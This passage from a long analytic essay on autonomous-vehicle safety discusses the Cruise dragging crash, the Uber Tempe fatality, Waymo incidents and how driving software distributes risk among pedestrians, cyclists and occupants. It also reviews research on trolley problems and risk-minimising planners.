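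Investigators are asking about the car's caution as well as its reactions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its inquiry, mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The agency wants to know whether the car was appropriately cautious in those conditions, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't name a cause. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Waymo could also test Koopman's claim itself. It says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates danger, so its engineers could start the simulation at the school's stop sign instead of when the girl appeared.

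The published accounts don't suggest that the car had to choose between two people, so a ranking of lives would not have helped the girl. Driving 2 mph slower would probably have left her unharmed, which supports risk minimisation as strongly as a single crash can. The crash also shows that an instruction to "drive cautiously" must specify how cautiously and on which streets.

### Reasons for leaving the choice out

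Companies and their defenders give several reasons for not programming a choice between victims, and some are much better than others.

One argument for avoiding dilemmas is that sensors can't reliably tell how old people are or how many there are. This is true of passengers in another vehicle, and of anyone who is visible for only a fraction of a second, as the girl in Santa Monica was. But perception software already has to recognise children, and it can also count three adults on an open crossing in daylight. The argument is sound for cases where people are hard to detect or identify, which will become fewer each year.

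Chatham and Hölzer's argument that swerves are uncertain is better because it involves no judgement about anybody's worth, but it doesn't cover every case. Waymo's own model of a competent human sometimes swerves, so the company evidently thinks swerving can be right. And when a wheel has come off or the brakes have failed, every option is uncertain.

Dilemmas are also rare. In 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 24 crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Probably only a few of these, if any, were dilemmas, in which avoiding one person would have endangered another. Nearly half of the 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and a car that another driver hits from behind at a red light usually has no choice to make. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and attributed most of them to human error.

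So an engineer who wants to prevent injuries should work on school streets before trolley problems. Trolley problems still deserve attention, because rare events add up over the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. At Waymo's rate of serious crashes, that much driving would produce about 35,000 of them annually. If one in a thousand were a true dilemma, there would be about 35 dilemmas a year, and the same few companies' software would handle them all in much the same way.

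Companies have another reason to avoid these dilemmas in Germany and the rest of the EU, where the law bars cars from ranking people by personal characteristics. This can't be Waymo's main reason, since all five cities in its crash data are in the US.

The remaining reasons to avoid dilemmas are liability and public anger. An injured person's lawyer can show a written preference to a jury, and a newspaper can turn it into the sort of headline that Mercedes got in 2016. The public can be quick to blame the machine. In June 2026 a Waymo hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in London. O'Malley (2026), in a newsletter article on robotaxis in Britain, reports that a human was driving, but many people online took a photograph of the scene as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. Slotkin argues that people compare machines with an idealised version of themselves, since nearly every driver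 claims to be above average. The risk to a company is serious, since one badly handled collision in 2023 helped to end the robotaxi company Cruise.

Fear of lawsuits almost certainly influences what companies say. It gives them a reason not to write a preference down, but they may still have one. It also makes their statements less useful as evidence. Every company gains by saying that its cars avoid dilemmas, so a company whose software favoured passengers would probably say the same thing as one whose software didn't.

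### Priorities that nobody wrote down

A company can also have a preference without knowing it, because much of today's driving software, including Tesla's and Waymo's, learns from data. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo combines fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict how other road users will behave. Such a system can acquire a weight for pedestrians in at least two ways without anyone entering one.

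A network that learns by copying human drivers also copies habits they would not have defended. In a small experiment in Portland, Oregon, Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins (2015) had black and white men wait at the same crossing. About twice as many cars passed the black men before one stopped. A network that learned from those drivers might give way less readily to black pedestrians, even if no engineer had labelled anyone's race, because the cameras record skin colour. Leaving race out of the code is therefore not enough to rule out the habit, though the experiment doesn't show that any robotaxi has it.

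The other way is to use rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers training the network in simulation subtract 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000,000 points for a collision. Driving a 200 m school street at 17 mph instead of 15 saves 3.5 seconds, so the network scores higher on average at 17 mph whenever the extra chance of a collision is below 3.5 in a million. With a penalty of 10,000,000 points, that threshold would be 0.35 in a million. In both cases, the engineers chose a large number that made the car drive sensibly in tests, without deciding how much danger to a child is worth 3.5 seconds.

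A programmer could even decide by accident whether a car takes the number of people into account, just by choosing when a simulation ends. Many simulations stop at the first collision, so the penalty for hitting a group of three is the same as for hitting one person. If the programmers instead let the simulation run on and subtract points for each person struck, the network will learn to steer towards the smaller group. Germany's Ethics Commission couldn't agree on whether a car should do that.

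This problem is worse in real dilemmas because they are so rare. The training data may contain no case like the child and the cyclist, so the network will respond as it learned to in scenes that looked similar. Waymo's onboard check of each trajectory presumably wouldn't help it choose between two lawful trajectories that would each hit somebody.

Some newer models generate explanations for their decisions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, outputs its reasoning as text along with the path it proposes. The reasoning is useful only if it matches what the car does, and Nvidia's researchers had to train the model specifically to make the two agree more often.

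Testing the car's behaviour is more promising than reading its explanations. A regulator could have a company run the same simulated emergency twice, with the only change being to replace an adult pedestrian with a child, or one pedestrian with three, and compare the car's paths. The regulator would have to fix the pedestrians' movements in advance, because otherwise a car that kept further from the child might be allowing for the chance that she would run. Thousands of such pairs would show what the software had learned to favour, including things its makers never intended. The company could keep its cost function private, but it would have to be willing to learn the results.

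## The Cruise collision of 2023 and cautious defaults that do harm

Risk minimisation relies on defaults, which are actions such as braking, stopping or pulling over that a car takes when its software lacks the information to choose a better one. These defaults can injure people. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road while pulling over to get out of the way of traffic.

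### The crash at 5th and Market

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the causes of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged their timelines and added a safety engineer's criticism.

At 9:29 pm, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

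| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software orders braking and a slight swerve |
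| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Neither investigation suggests that the robotaxi had to choose between her and anyone else, so this wasn't a dilemma. It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed, would have prevented any contact. It also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Both findings are plausible, but Exponent also states in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable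 even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the robotaxi needed to brake.

Koopman complains that Exponent keeps switching its standard of comparison between a highly capable robot and an ordinary driver. He also criticizes the robotaxi's driving before the emergency. It accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still in its lane, because its software predicted she would leave it in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care for a pedestrian on a crossing. The software then predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could have met, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

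If the robotaxi had driven more cautiously by staying at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 13 m away when she landed, by a rough estimate from the published speeds. Even with the same half-second delay before the braking command, it could have stopped in about 7 m.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

When a self-driving car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. This is usually a stop, but the best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. Cruise's cars could finish the trip with a minor fault, but they pulled over for a more serious one and stopped in their lane if the main driving system failed completely.

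After a collision, the software estimated what the car had hit and on which side, then chose a response. For a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay there. For a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, it would pull over.

The software used tracking data from the moment before the impact to work out where it had occurred. At that moment the woman was so low and close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map also had the edge of that lane wrong. It set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

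The software never recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The car stopped only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the resulting difference in wheel speeds triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

Pulling over is usually sensible, because a stationary car blocks traffic and another driver may run into it. Koopman suspects that Cruise also had its reputation in mind, since its robotaxis had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. He notes that a "minimal risk condition" need not minimise risk. The standard definition is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and it does not cover the risk to someone under the car.

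Pulling over by default can be the wrong choice when a person may be under the car. To use invented numbers, suppose a car has hit something it can't identify, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a person is underneath. Waiting a minute for a remote operator carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally serious crash from behind, so moving is 100 times as dangerous as waiting. After a puncture on an empty street, there is almost no chance that someone is underneath, so the car should pull over.

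In San Francisco, Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so it would not have had to wait long for them, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for their confirmation among the ways Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely.

### What happened to Cruise

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials that day, planning to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

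On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere and, according to NHTSA (2023), recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut 24% of its workforce. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that by January the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

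Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman thinks that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its service. If so, the company might have survived its bad default if it had been open about it.

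### The second that Uber's software waited

Cruise's software acted almost instantly on a wrong classification. Five years earlier, Uber's software had delayed after correctly detecting an emergency.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road with a bicycle outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona (final report: NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, the NTSB's chairman said in Fox 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*. According to the preliminary findings in Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018),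 the car was travelling at 43 mph when the system determined, 1.3 seconds before impact, that it needed to brake hard, and it hit her at 39 mph.

Uber's engineers had deliberately limited emergency braking. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, as reported by KQED, Uber disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to prevent "erratic vehicle behavior". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports in more detail that a feature called "action suppression" held back any planned braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and handed control to the human safety driver in the meantime.

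That second mattered a great deal. Assume the same brakes as in the earlier example, with a 0.2-second delay and braking at 8 m/s²:

- Distance to Herzberg at 1.3 seconds: 19.2 × 1.3 = 25 m.
- Distance left after the delay: 25 − 3.8 = 21.2 m.
- Speed at impact after immediate braking: √(19.2² − 2 × 8 × 21.2) ≈ 5.5 m/s, or about 12 mph.

At 12 mph, the car would have had about a tenth of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph. After a one-second wait, the same brakes would have worked for only a tenth of a second and slowed the car by about 2 mph. Slowing down as soon as the sensors detected something near the road would have been better still, since the car was then more than 100 m away and needed only about 27 m to stop.

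Uber relied on the human driver to make up for all this. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. But Uber's chosen default depended on a bored person taking over within a second.

### The cost of needless braking

Uber's engineers had a real problem to solve, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag can injure its passengers and may be hit from behind. In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up from behind, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

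It is hard to tell how often needless braking leads to a crash, because Waymo's count of front-to-rear collisions doesn't separate cars that braked needlessly from cars that were waiting at a red light.

Engineers still have to decide how sure the software must be before it brakes. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the car should brake when

p × harm of not braking > (1 − p) × harm of braking for nothing

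Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to brake for a real pedestrian causes a harm of 0.8, and that needless hard braking on a quiet street causes an expected harm of 0.002, mostly to people in the car behind. The car should then brake whenever the probability p that the pedestrian is real is above about 0.25%, even though up to 400 alarms would be false for each real one. With a lorry close behind, needless braking might cause a harm of 0.02, which raises the threshold to about 2.4%.

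The threshold therefore balances a pedestrian's safety against that of the people in the car and behind it. Engineers who rely on risk minimisation may never intend to compare road users, but they do so when they set how sensitive the brakes are. Uber's one-second wait put nearly all the risk of a missed alarm on people like Herzberg.

### Robotaxis that block the road

Stopping can also do harm even when the car hasn't hit anyone. In the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote team couldn't keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, a number the company had earlier refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City officials counted stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. About 800 robotaxis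 had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once.

People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo's crash statistics don't include any harm caused when stopped cars delay emergency services.

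Asking a human for help is a sensible default when one car can't determine how to proceed, but it works badly when hundreds of cars need help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remote team can answer ten requests a minute and normally gets two. If a power cut raises that to 20, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. He wrote for Stanford CIS that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

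Similar trouble continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found that Waymos had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

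On 8 July the head of the federal regulator wrote to every developer of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) had documented overcautious cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, as well as cars that drove straight into emergency scenes or didn't respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

### Faults of perception and faults of principle

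One way to sort these failures is to ask whether the car would have behaved well if its software had interpreted the scene correctly. The Cruise car would have stayed where it was if its software had identified the crash as a frontal collision with a person, so the dragging was a fault of perception, along with the error in the map.

But the car also needs a rule for when its perception is poor, and choosing that rule is a matter of principle. Cruise's software had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, lost her, and then detected a collision with something it treated as a possible person. Its designers did not require it to ask a human before driving on. Better lidar might have prevented this mistake, but no sensor can detect everything under a car.

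Uber's crash also combined a fault of perception, the confused classification, with a fault of principle. The one-second wait applied even after the software had correctly determined that it needed to brake. In the power cut, perception seems to have worked fairly well, since the cars recognised the dark traffic lights. The main fault was a confirmation policy that didn't account for hundreds of requests at once.

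Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind the Cruise crash. Koopman concludes that engineers must also look for "functional insufficiencies", cases where a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. NHTSA's letter uses the same term for cars that can't cope with emergency scenes.

### How far engineering has fixed the problem

Companies reply that they can correct such failures with better software, and they have often done so. Cruise updated its software and told regulators that the new version would have kept the robotaxi stationary after the collision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and had already trained more than 25,000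 first responders to deal with its cars.

The power-cut update is good engineering because it gives the car new information. A car with data showing that the whole district has lost power has less need to send a query about each junction, so it can stop less often without taking more risk. Without new information, engineers can only make the car quicker or slower to act, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. If Koopman is right about Cruise's motives, complaints about stranded cars helped make Cruise's car too quick to move.

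Companies can also fix only the failures they have thought of. After the Cruise crash, staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that engineers need a methodical way to find hazards because they are poor judges of what is realistic. NHTSA likewise refuses to accept emergency scenes as rare "edge cases", and it is right, since fires and road accidents happen every day in a large city.

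Regulators have begun to demand more from self-driving car companies. Texas will require robotaxi fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces work on national performance standards and the first major federal safety guidance for developers since 2017. In January 2024, Cruise offered to settle a dispute with another California regulator by paying $75,000 and reporting more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions.

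The problem hasn't gone away. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). A standard that only punished stalled cars would encourage this behaviour. Regulators could instead limit how long a car may block a lane, and separately forbid a car that may have hit a person from moving until a human has checked that nobody is underneath.

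## Overtaking a cyclist and the risk that remains

A car's braking threshold divides risk between a pedestrian in front and the people in the car behind. Ordinary driving also divides risk, even when nobody comes close to a crash. When a car passes a cyclist, its software must determine how much room to leave, how fast to go, how long to wait and whether to cross a lane line. Each of these choices can make one person slightly safer and another slightly less safe.

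### A million passes

In German towns, drivers must leave at least 1.5 m when they pass a cyclist. Suppose a lane is 3.25 m wide, the cyclist's outer elbow is 1.1 m from the kerb, and the car is 2 m wide with its mirrors. The cyclist, the gap and the car take up 4.6 m, so the car has to cross the centre line by 1.35 m. If the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h, and the car must gain 30 m on her, the pass takes 3.6 seconds. The car covers 50 m in that time, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the pass needs at least 100 m of clear road.

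The more room the car leaves the cyclist, the closer it comes to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented numbers for three settings that a company might choose for its fleet. The car occupants include people in oncoming cars.

| Setting | Cyclists injured per million passes | Car occupants injured per million passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pass wide | 1 | 4 | 5 |
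| Wait for a long gap, then pass wide | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The car nearly always gets by without hurting anyone, so no single pass here is a dilemma. But an engineer who switches the fleet from wide passes to close ones can expect two more injured cyclists and three fewer injured occupants per million passes.

If the car can't wait, a company that wants the fewest injuries will choose the close pass. A company that counts a cyclist's injury as more than one and a half times as bad as an occupant's will choose the wide pass. Two reasons for giving the cyclist's injury more weight are that cyclists have no bodywork to protect them and pose little danger to others.

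Protecting the worst-off person doesn't settle the choice either, because the answer depends on who would suffer the four injuries in the wide pass. If they would all happen to the car's passenger, her risk is 4 in a million, higher than anyone's in the close pass, so the close pass is better by this rule. If she and one oncoming driver share the injuries equally, each has a risk of 2 in a million. The wide pass is then better, because the cyclist's risk in the close pass is 3 in a million.

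Waiting is much safer, but it takes longer. At an average wait of 20 seconds per pass, a million passes add about 5,600 hours. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, gives the values the US transport department used then: $26.44 for an hour of personal travel and $9.1 million for preventing a death. At those values, preventing one injury by waiting instead of passing closely costs about $73,000. Waiting would be worth that cost if just 1 in 120 of the prevented injuries would have been fatal, even if preventing the others counted for nothing. With five more cars stuck behind, the cost is six times as high, so about 1 in 20 would have to be fatal. Some of the drivers behind may also lose patience and overtake badly.

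So waiting is a good way to minimise risk here, but the aim of minimising risk doesn't settle how long to wait or who should bear the remaining risk.

### Risk shifted across a fleet

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argues that all driving is risk management and that how the risk is distributed is partly an ethical matter. His best example is a Google patent from 2014, in which a self-driving car is in the middle of three lanes, with a large lorry on its right and a small car on its left. The self-driving car moves slightly left, away from the lorry, to reduce its own risk. Many human drivers do the same, and Goodall accepts that this lowers the overall risk. But the people in the other car now bear more of it because their car is small. He says this wouldn't matter much if it were one driver's habit, but it could if every driverless car followed it as a rule.

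Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, call this kind of problem a "statistical trolley". As Krügel and Uhl (2022) summarise it in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, one pass will almost certainly end well, but if the same situation occurs a million times, some crashes are unavoidable. A bull bar, the metal guard on the front of some cars, raises a similar problem. It can protect the car and make a collision worse for a pedestrian. It may be impossible to prove that the bar made the difference in a single crash, but injury statistics can show the effect.

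Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, explains why such mundane situations are harder for a company than for a driver. A person can follow an instruction to slow down near a crossing without working out exactly how much. Software needs a more specific instruction, which depends on how close the next car is and how many people are likely to be nearby at that hour. Every car with the same software then follows that instruction at every crossing, so a small difference in how much the cars slow down adds up to a sizeable number of injuries.

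Goodall and Himmelreich both show how a company could unintentionally treat poor areas worse. Goodall imagines software that uses past legal settlements to decide how much room to leave pedestrians in each district. If injured people in poor districts settled for less because they were poor, the car would pass closer to pedestrians there. Himmelreich, drawing on work by the legal scholar Bryan Casey, points out that American courts base damages partly on lost income. If an injury cost a manufacturer $3 million in a rich district and $1 million in a poor one, the manufacturer could tolerate three times as many injuries in the poor district for the same expected cost. This could happen even if the car's planning software used a map of expected costs and no data about personal characteristics.

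Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany how a self-driving car should share out everyday risk. They showed each person one of 29 scenes, with the car between two other road users, and let them move it left or right in 99 small steps. The middle position made a crash least likely. Moving towards one side raised the chance of hitting whoever was there, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

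On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, even though this made a crash more likely overall. They did much the same when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car. This was more generous than in the 2015 surveys, where people wanted to buy cars that protected them. Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others. Cyclists' fragility can't explain it, since every collision was equally fatal.

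They propose that software trained on such judgements could reflect a kind of public consensus. I would want more evidence than this survey before accepting that, and a regulator should too.

Of the 4,104 participants, 56% failed at least one of the two comprehension questions and were excluded from the results, so the remaining 1,807 may not represent the country. Software that gave more room to cars carrying more people would also be counting people, which Germany's Ethics Commission could not agree to allow.

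### Do trolley cases still help?

If the important choices are about lane position, philosophers may have spent too long on the trolley problem. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) writes that philosophers still disagree about the value of comparing the two. One of his objections with Jilles Smids is that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about outcomes that are certain. If so, a company can't decide what to do about a risk of 3 in a million by asking whether it is right to kill one person to save five.

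Himmelreich adds that a trolley case may be close to impossible on a real road, because it requires both a crash that the car can't avoid and enough control to choose the victim. A slow car has that control, but hitting a wall will only injure its passenger, so the two harms aren't equal. A car fast enough to kill its passenger probably can't be steered precisely. This is a good objection to Millar's tunnel, but it is weaker when both people at risk are outside the car, like the child and the cyclist, because even a fairly slow car can seriously hurt either of them.

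He also thinks trolley cases lead to the wrong kind of answer, because they are about what one person should do, whereas a society whose members disagree needs a political compromise.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that the thought experiments are useful even if the crashes they describe never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but is still useful for real ones. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and save the crowd. Most people would presumably allow the car to brake, so minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters.

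His answer to Nyholm and Smids uses the standard formula for decisions under risk:

expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Keeling argues that trolley cases help determine the values needed to calculate an expected value. He concedes that trolley cases make poor instructions for a car, which often won't know how many people are at risk. He replies to Himmelreich that public acceptance is necessary but not enough, since a society could agree on something immoral.

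Keeling is right that trolley cases are relevant. In the passing example, somebody has to decide whether a cyclist's injury counts for more than an occupant's, and a thought experiment may help. But the distinctions that philosophers draw from trolley cases don't carry over easily to small risks. If a strong duty not to kill became an equally strong duty not to impose a 3-in-a-million risk, nobody could drive. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concludes that none of the principles produced by the trolley debate "can handle the problem of garden-variety risk."

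In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) assumes that one should divert the trolley in the trolley problem, but still concludes that a car shouldn't swerve around someone unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. That rule is workable in emergencies, but if a company applied it to ordinary driving, a car could hardly ever move out to pass a cyclist, because doing so imposes some risk on oncoming traffic.

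### What experts would have the car do

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They included engineers, psychologists, ethicists and a lawyer, and nearly all of the 18 were from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain.

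The researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency and comfort. They then showed a video in which a self-driving car taking someone to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

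Many of the experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, because its makers would have programmed it to obey the law. Several expected the human to take control and overtake. Only one, the lawyer, explicitly said the car should stay behind, while at least six said it should overtake, even across the line. They argued that following the cyclist for a long time holds up traffic, frustrates the car's passengers and makes the cyclist nervous.

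Some experts thought it safer to stay behind the cyclist, while others thought it safer to pass than to let a queue build up. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should always put safety first and obey the law by default, but depart from it in limited ways when obeying would defeat more important values, provided safety is "fully maintained".

That condition avoids the hardest part of the problem. No pass is perfectly safe, and leaving the cyclist more room may make the oncoming driver less safe. One of the experts similarly said that a car which accepted no risk might never move. The interviews are still a useful record of what specialists care about. However, the interviewers' questions about the video were about what the car would do, so the experts who said what it should do were volunteering an opinion.

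A company that lets its cars cross the line also has to decide how sure the software must be that the road is clear. Goodall gives 98% and 99.99% as examples. If the software's confidence is accurate, the road will turn out not to be clear in 20,000 of every million passes at 98%, and in 100 of every million at 99.99%. Most of those passes would end with somebody braking, but engineers who set the required confidence would also be choosing how often other people have to brake.

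### A planner that learned to wait

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to handle everyday risk, instead of writing a formula for each manoeuvre. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others.

The network earns points for keeping up its speed and making progress. Reaching the destination is worth 25 points. Hitting another vehicle costs 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15, the same as driving off the road. A separate limit applies to risk, which the researchers calculate with the harm formula and ethical principles of the Munich planner. In simplified form, training maximises

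reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

The training program raises the weight λ when the risk cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. Engineers therefore choose the limit, and the program calculates λ. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the program replays them more often than uneventful ones.

Li and Okhrin compared an ethical version, which counts everyone's risk, with a selfish version, which counts only the car's own, and a standard version, which has no risk term. The table shows average risks under the strictest limit, 0.6.

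| Version | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, as it did with the Munich planner. Li and Okhrin also report that the ethical version protects its own car better than the selfish version does. This is true at two of the three limits they tried, but at the loosest limit the selfish version protected its own car better (0.025 against 0.031).

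In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to pass with very little room, as did two versions of the ethical planner with a component removed. The full planner stayed behind the cyclist and kept the risk to others at about 0.1.

Waiting was clearly right in that scene, but the test doesn't show how the planner would pass a cyclist when the opposite lane is partly free. That is when it would have to divide the risk. The researchers also assumed that the car detects everyone reliably. They calculated the risk to cyclists and pedestrians from the paths those people actually took, with some random error added, and no car on the road has that information. The limit of 0.6 is hard to interpret because it is a running total of several principles.

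### The European recommendations of 2020

In 2020, an expert group that advised the European Commission on driverless vehicles published 20 recommendations, with Bonnefon as first-named author. Two of them deal with how risk is distributed.

One concerns vulnerable road users. The group recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where necessary to give them the same level of protection as other people. The cars should adapt to them rather than the other way around.

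The other concerns dilemmas. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It considered the car's behaviour acceptable if that behaviour follows from the way the car distributes risk all the time, provided that the aim is safer roads and more equality between kinds of road user. On this view, a company needs a defensible policy for passing cyclists in everyday traffic, and doesn't need a special rule for the child and the cyclist.

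Suryana and colleagues object that the recommendations on crashes assume the crash is unavoidable and so don't fully address routine driving. That is a fair criticism of the wording about dilemmas, but the recommendation on vulnerable road users also covers routine driving.

"The same level of protection" is harder to measure, because equal risk per pass can mean unequal risk per person. In the table of passes, waiting injures one cyclist and one occupant per million passes. Suppose a regular cyclist is passed 10,000 times a year and a regular passenger rides in a car that passes 500 cyclists a year. Over 40 years, the cyclist can expect 0.4 injuries, which is 20 times the passenger's 0.02 if she bears all the occupants' risk. Regulators would have to say whether they want equal risk per pass or per person.

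### Pedestrians the software detects late

A planner that gives everyone's risk the same weight can still put some people in more danger, because it can only protect people the perception software has detected.

Sensors can detect some people less easily than others. A child 1.1 m tall fills about 40% as much of a camera image as an adult of 1.75 m at the same distance, and a parked car hides more of her. In poor light, a camera also records less contrast between a dark background and dark skin or clothing. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less.

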